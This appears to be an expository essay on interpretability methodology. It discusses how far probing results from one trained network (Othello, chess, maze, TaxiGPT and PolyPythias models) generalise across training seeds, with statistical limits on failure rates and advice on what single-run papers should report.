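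Performance improved sharply at similar checkpoints in every seed, although the final level varied. The largest increases in attention to the clarifying word, such as "marinated", came between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and even the full set has no checkpoints between those two. The head that attended most strongly to the clarifying word was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest.

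In the original Pythia model of this size, disabling the attention of two heads in layer 3 impaired this ability more than disabling that of two other heads in the same layer. Rivière and Trott did not repeat this test on the other seeds, so the heads in layer 4 of those models may or may not play the same role. They describe the seeds as sharing one sequence of training data, but PolyPythias varied both the initial weights and the data order, so either could have determined which layer the heads formed in.

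### Four seeds with a similar overall structure

Similar structure can also appear when different heads do the work. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, trained four seeds of a much smaller language model, with 3 million parameters and 16 attention heads in two layers. For each head and each token in a text, they calculated a susceptibility, which measures how small changes to the head's weights affect both the overall loss and the prediction of that token:

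susceptibility = −covariance(change in overall loss, loss on this token − overall loss)

A negative susceptibility suggests that the head helps to predict the token, and a positive one that it makes the token less likely. Each token has 16 susceptibilities, one per head, which Wang and colleagues used to map the tokens so that those with similar values lie close together.

The maps had very similar shapes in all four seeds, with word endings, repeated patterns and spaces in similar places. But the attention heads that copied repeated patterns differed between seeds. In the table, the first digit is the layer and the second is the head's number within that layer.

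| Seed | Previous-token heads | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0:1, 0:4 | 1:6, 1:7 |
| 2 | 0:1 | 1:0 |
| 3 | 0:4 | 1:6 |
| 4 | 0:0, 0:3 | 1:1, 1:3 |

The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, because swapping two of them doesn't change the model's predictions. A more meaningful difference is that two of the models used two heads of each kind, while the other two used only one.

The maps also developed differently between seeds. In all four seeds, tokens that followed a run of spaces ended up in a distinct part of the map, which Wang and colleagues call the spacing fin. In seeds 1 and 2, these tokens first separated from the rest and later rejoined them, but no separation was visible in seeds 3 and 4.

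Timing may partly explain that difference. Wang and colleagues drew the maps at only four steps (900, 9,000, 17,500 and 49,900), chosen to match stages in the development of seed 1. The stages of the other seeds began and ended at slightly different steps. If the tokens in seeds 3 and 4 separated and rejoined between two of the mapped steps, the maps would not show it.

### World state in the released models

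No published study appears to have probed the PolyPythias seeds for locations, dates or the changing state of the people and objects in a text. Coreference is the closest of the seven linguistic tasks, but a coreference probe can only test whether a model connects "she" with "Anna", not whether it tracks where Anna is after she leaves the room.

Such a study would need no new training. Researchers could write short stories in which objects move between boxes, then probe for each object's location at every checkpoint of all ten seeds. Probes on the models at step 0 and on the words alone would serve as baselines. Researchers could also edit the encoded locations. The main risk is that models with at most 410 million parameters may track such changes poorly. If scores were low in every seed for that reason, researchers would learn little about variation.

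The spacing of the checkpoints would also limit how precisely the study could measure when the representation forms. After step 1,000, the spacing adds a rounding error with a standard deviation of about 290 steps. If the representation formed around step 5,000, variation between seeds of less than about 6% would be hard to distinguish from this error.

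## What a single training run can establish

Most studies of world representations analyse one network per setting. A finding about that network could support four different claims about networks trained in the same way:

- A world representation can form.
- It usually forms.
- It forms at a certain time, or before or after something else.
- It takes a certain form, such as a linear encoding in the middle layers.

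One run can establish only the first claim, that this kind of training can produce a board representation. If a probe and an edit both succeed on one network, that claim holds however many later runs fail. The other three claims describe how runs are distributed, and one run is a single draw from that distribution. One run can still show that the timing or form observed in it is possible, which is enough to refute a universal claim. For example, one network that learned the legal moves before the board would disprove the claim that networks always learn the board first.

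### The limit on the failure rate

Suppose a share f of seeds fails to form the representation. The chance that n independent seeds all succeed is (1 − f)^n. The 95% upper limit on f is the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Seeds, all successful | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
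| 59 | 5% |

The three standard Othello networks of Brodjian and colleagues all succeeded. On this evidence alone, the true failure rate could still be as high as 63%, the one-sided 95% upper limit. A two-sided 95% interval would extend to 71%.

The formula applies only if the researchers report every run. If half of all seeds fail and a team trains five networks, there is a 97% chance that at least one will succeed. A team that publishes only its best network therefore reveals very little about the failure rate.

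### Evidence from similar networks

The upper limit on the failure rate depends only on the number of seeds, but researchers often have evidence from similar networks too. One way to include it is to start by treating all failure rates as equally likely. After n successes, the 95% upper limit is then 1 − 0.05^(1/(n + 1)), and each success from a similar network can add a fraction of 1 to n.

If a team trains one new Othello network and it encodes the board, the upper limit on the failure rate is 78% without other evidence. Brodjian and colleagues trained six networks on the two Othello games where training clearly improved decoding, and all six succeeded. If each of those counts as half a run, then together with the new run n is 4, and the limit falls to 45%. How much to discount the earlier runs is a matter of judgement, but the discount should be steep if the new network is much smaller,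 because it may be near the size at which only some runs learn.

Theory can also justify more confidence in a single run. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues predicted what their networks would encode before looking for it. They trained small transformers on symbols produced by random processes with a few hidden states. An ideal predictor would keep a probability for each hidden state and update it after every symbol. For one process with three hidden states, the possible sets of probabilities form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. A linear map from the network's activations reproduced this fractal. The pattern disappeared when they shuffled which probabilities went with which sequence. Another researcher later found the same geometry in recurrent networks.

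The prediction depends only on the data-generating process, so it should apply to every seed that learns to predict almost perfectly. The same reasoning applies to Othello, where the board determines which moves can follow. But this reasoning concerns what information a network needs, not how the network encodes it. For a second process that Shai and colleagues studied, someone has built a transformer by hand that predicts perfectly without encoding the probabilities linearly. Experiments with several seeds are therefore still needed to find out whether trained networks usually use a linear encoding.

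### How many seeds the main studies used

Three other studies are often cited alongside the original Othello work or build on it. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two transformers on 16 million human chess games and recovered the board with linear probes. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) studied two networks that find paths through mazes. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on Othello games with different rules, and on mixtures of two games. The most recent study, *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, September 2026), is about street maps.

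| Study | World state | Networks analysed | Training seeds per network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Othello board | One for random games, one for tournament games | Not stated |
| Karvonen | Chess board | One with 8 layers, one with 16 | Not stated |
| Spies and colleagues | Maze connections | Two, chosen from a larger set | Not stated |
| Shai and colleagues | Probabilities of hidden states | One for each of two processes | Not stated in the main text |
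| Chawla and colleagues | Boards in Othello variants | Eight | One |
| Beckmann and colleagues | Position on a street map | Five released by other teams, one trained for the study | One for the network they trained |

Readers learn more when researchers report a single training run than when they give no number, because in the second case the researchers may have trained one network or picked the best of several. Chawla and colleagues say that they trained every network once, with seed 42, because of limited computing power. Spies and colleagues trained many networks with different settings and chose the best for each of two ways of encoding position in the sequence. Their networks are good evidence that a maze representation can form, but they may not be typical.

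Other teams have replicated the Othello finding. Chawla and colleagues found a linear encoding of discs as "mine" or "yours". *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* reports that seven model families, each trained with and without earlier language training, made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time on the full set of random games. These replications changed more than the seed. Agreement across different set-ups is in some ways stronger evidence than agreement between seeds, but it does not show how often any one design fails. Teams may also be less likely to publish networks that failed.

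Two teams can also disagree about the same run. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on taxi rides through Manhattan and concluded from one model's routes that it was far from having learned the street map. Beckmann and colleagues examined that model's weights and found an accurate map. The model sometimes lost track of its position on the map, which led to impossible routes. A difference in seeds can't explain this disagreement, because both teams studied the same model.

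A precise result may still come from only one network. In a network trained on two versions of Othello, Chawla and colleagues looked for the attention head in layer 5 that did most to distinguish the games. Head 5 came first in all 1,000 random resamplings of the test positions. This shows that its rank didn't depend on the choice of test positions, but a retrained network could use another head or layer.

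### The order of emergence in TaxiGPT

Beckmann and colleagues call the taxi networks TaxiGPT. Each network predicts the next turn from a starting point, a destination and the turns so far. To see how these abilities develop, the researchers trained a smaller version for 300,000 steps with seed 1234 and analysed 12 checkpoints, seven of which are in the table. "Legal moves" is how often the network's encoding of an intersection gave exactly the right set of legal turns. "Direction error" is the error in the direction to the destination, which would be 90° by chance. The last two columns give the share of intersections that could be identified from the activations at least 50% and at least 90% of the time, respectively.

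| Step | Legal moves | Direction error | Located at least 50% of the time | Located at least 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.5% | 77.7° | 1.4% | 0.4% |
| 700 | 38.6% | 32.9° | 20.4% | 3.8% |
| 1,500 | 86.8% | 24.6° | 43.5% | 8.8% |
| 3,000 | 98.0% | 20.5° | 80.4% | 21.8% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 20.3° | 96.6% | 40.4% |
| 10,000 | 99.4% | 19.4° | 99.6% | 71.1% |
| 300,000 | 98.8% | 18.3° | 100.0% | 99.6% |

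The network learned legal moves and the direction of the goal before it could locate itself precisely, though Beckmann and colleagues limit this conclusion to "the run studied". The size of the gap between learning legal moves and learning location also depends on the threshold used for location. Based on interpolation between checkpoints, the legal-move score passes 50% at about step 890. Half of the intersections reach the 50% standard at about step 1,800 and the 90% standard at about step 6,600.

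How likely other seeds are to show the same order depends on the standard for location. For a rough estimate, suppose that this run is typical and that both onset times vary independently between seeds, following lognormal distributions with a coefficient of variation of 41%, as in Sahasrabudhe's selector task. The order would then reverse in fewer than 0.1% of runs under the strict standard and about 11% under the looser one.

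Legal moves can also be expected to come before exact position because the map has 4,516 intersections but only 104 different sets of legal moves. The network can learn which set applies without knowing exactly where it is, but if it knew its exact position, it could already work out the legal moves. At step 3,000, 96% of intersections were encoded closest to the average for their own set, although few could be located reliably. A network doesn't have to go through a coarse stage first, though, since one of Zhang and Li's three LSTMs tracked rearranged objects without first learning parity. No similar argument predicts whether legal moves or goal direction should come first, and the two developed close together.

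The choice of layer could also distort the order. The researchers measured location at layer 40 throughout, because that layer worked best in the finished network. If another layer encoded location more clearly early in training, the true onset was earlier than the one in the table.

Two training runs provide evidence about the final representation, but only one shows the order in which it developed. One of the released networks has the same architecture and training objective as the new one, though it trained for longer. In the released network, 99.7% of intersections met the 90% standard, compared with 99.6% in the new one. Location, legal moves and goal direction were each easiest to read at the same layer in both networks.

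### Five ways a board finding could generalize

Trott separates five axes along which a finding about one network might hold for another. Saying that a finding holds across two seeds of an Othello network could therefore mean five different things.

| Axis | Claim about the board representation |
|---|---|
| Functional | Both networks encode the board and use it to predict moves |
| Developmental | The board becomes decodable at a similar training step |
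| Positional | The board is easiest to read at the same layer or relative depth |
| Relational | The parts that encode the board feed into the same kinds of later parts |
| Configurational | The directions that encode the squares have the same geometric arrangement |

Trott considers the functional axis the minimum for saying that two networks contain the same mechanism. Agreement on one axis doesn't guarantee agreement on another. In his study of language models, for example, previous-token heads formed at similar times across seeds but not always in the same layers.

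The claim about where in the network the representation is can refer to an absolute layer or a relative depth. Karvonen found that the chess board was easiest to read at layer 6 of the 8-layer network, and that the 16-layer network didn't reach similar accuracy until layer 12. Both layers are three quarters of the way through their networks. But relative depth isn't constant in general. One 48-layer TaxiGPT network encoded location best at layer 18, while another with 48 layers but fewer activations per layer did so at layer 40.

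In both maze networks, attention heads in the first layer gather the two cells of each connection at the punctuation mark that follows them, where later layers can use the information. This similarity is relational, but the networks encode the connections differently. One encodes each connection as a single feature, while the other combines a specific feature with a general one shared by all connections. Spies and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from how the networks encode position in the sequence, but they had only one network of each kind, so it could also come from the seed. They found the same two-part code when they retrained the tool that extracts the features, which rules out chance in the tool but not in the network.

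Configurational comparisons need care because networks trained from two seeds can have the same arrangement in different orientations. Chawla and colleagues faced a similar problem when they trained a single network on standard Othello and a copy of the game with scrambled move symbols. The directions that encoded the two boards had a cosine similarity of about 0.03, but rotating one set to best match the other raised this to 0.98. Rotating random directions in the same way gave 0.68, so a comparison between seeds would also need a random baseline.

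### What counts as noise

Averaging over several seeds involves an assumption about the differences between them. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers who compare seeds implicitly treat these differences as noise rather than something to explain.

Suppose the board is easiest to read at layer 5 in six Othello networks and at layer 6 in four others. Someone building a monitor that reads the board from a fixed layer needs to know about this difference, but it doesn't matter for establishing whether networks track the board. Similarly, averaging over the two methods of tracking rearranged objects would hide that they fail in different ways.

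Biderman and colleagues recommend describing mechanisms at a level that stays the same across runs. A claim about one numbered neuron, for instance, is probably too specific. But almost any two networks will match if the description is abstract enough, which is partly why the clock and pizza dispute was hard to settle. Researchers can reduce this risk by choosing the level of description before they compare seeds.

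### When one run is enough

One training run is enough for an existence proof. Li and colleagues were responding to the argument that sequence models learn only surface statistics, and a single network that has and uses a representation of the board is a counterexample. That result doesn't show that transformers in general learn the board.

One run can also be enough when the question is about a specific model. A company that wants to know whether its deployed model tracks a user's location needs varied test inputs and reliable probes, but it doesn't need to know what other seeds would have done. Biderman and colleagues draw a similar distinction for research on which training examples cause a behaviour. Researchers can ask what would happen on average if the data were reshuffled and the model retrained, or they can ask how each example affected the existing model. Both questions are legitimate,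 but they can have different answers.

An audit of a deployed model may not apply to the next version, because that version comes from a new training run. Automated tools could repeat the analysis for each version, but Trott argues that researchers would still need a theory of which models are alike, if only to make sense of the results.

Most large models exist in only one version. Trott adds that the available models are not a representative sample, since companies and researchers built them for their own purposes. But a study doesn't have to cover every axis of variation. For example, comparing the layers at which different seeds encode a board requires only the finished networks, not checkpoints from earlier in training.

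### More small networks or one large one

The compute needed to train extra seeds is a serious objection for large models, but much less so for board-game models. Karvonen's 8-layer chess network took 72 hours to train on one graphics card, and the 16-layer one took 38 hours on four, or 152 card-hours. Training the 8-layer network twice would therefore have taken slightly less compute than training the 16-layer one once.

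The larger network showed that the board representation can also form at twice the depth, and it identified 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 99.1% for the smaller one. A second small run would have given a first indication of whether a 0.5-point difference is larger than the variation between seeds, but it would have lowered the upper limit on the failure rate only from 95% to 78%. The large network was therefore a reasonable choice for studying whether a representation can form, though several small networks are better for studying how often or when one forms.

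Claims about the order in which abilities appear need fewer seeds than claims about rare failures. If two abilities were equally likely to appear in either order, five runs would all show the predicted order only 3% of the time. Five matching runs are good evidence that the two orders aren't equally likely, but up to 45% of seeds could still show the reverse order.

Shorter training can also free up compute for more seeds. Chawla and colleagues trained each network for 250 passes through the data, although they report that training converged well before then. If 50 passes had been enough, they could have trained five seeds with the same compute.

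Small networks can't entirely replace large ones, because success rates may change with size. A sensible compromise is to train many small networks and one large one, then check whether the large network's result falls within the range of the small networks' results. If it doesn't, the cause could be its size or its seed, and only another large run could help determine which.

### What a single-run paper should report

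Researchers who report a single run should state the seed, what the seed controlled, and how many networks they trained, including any they discarded. If they selected the network, they should explain how. They should also state what varied for each error bar.

Papers that make claims about timing should report the raw score at every checkpoint, so that readers can try other thresholds. Beckmann and colleagues publish these scores, so readers can see how much the gap between legal moves and location depends on the threshold. A paper based on one run should also say that "the board became decodable by step 10,000 in this run", because "the board becomes decodable by step 10,000" is a prediction about other seeds.

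Researchers who report a single run should release the training code, data and exact settings as well as the weights. Others can use the weights to check the analysis of that run, but they need the code, data and settings to train a second seed.
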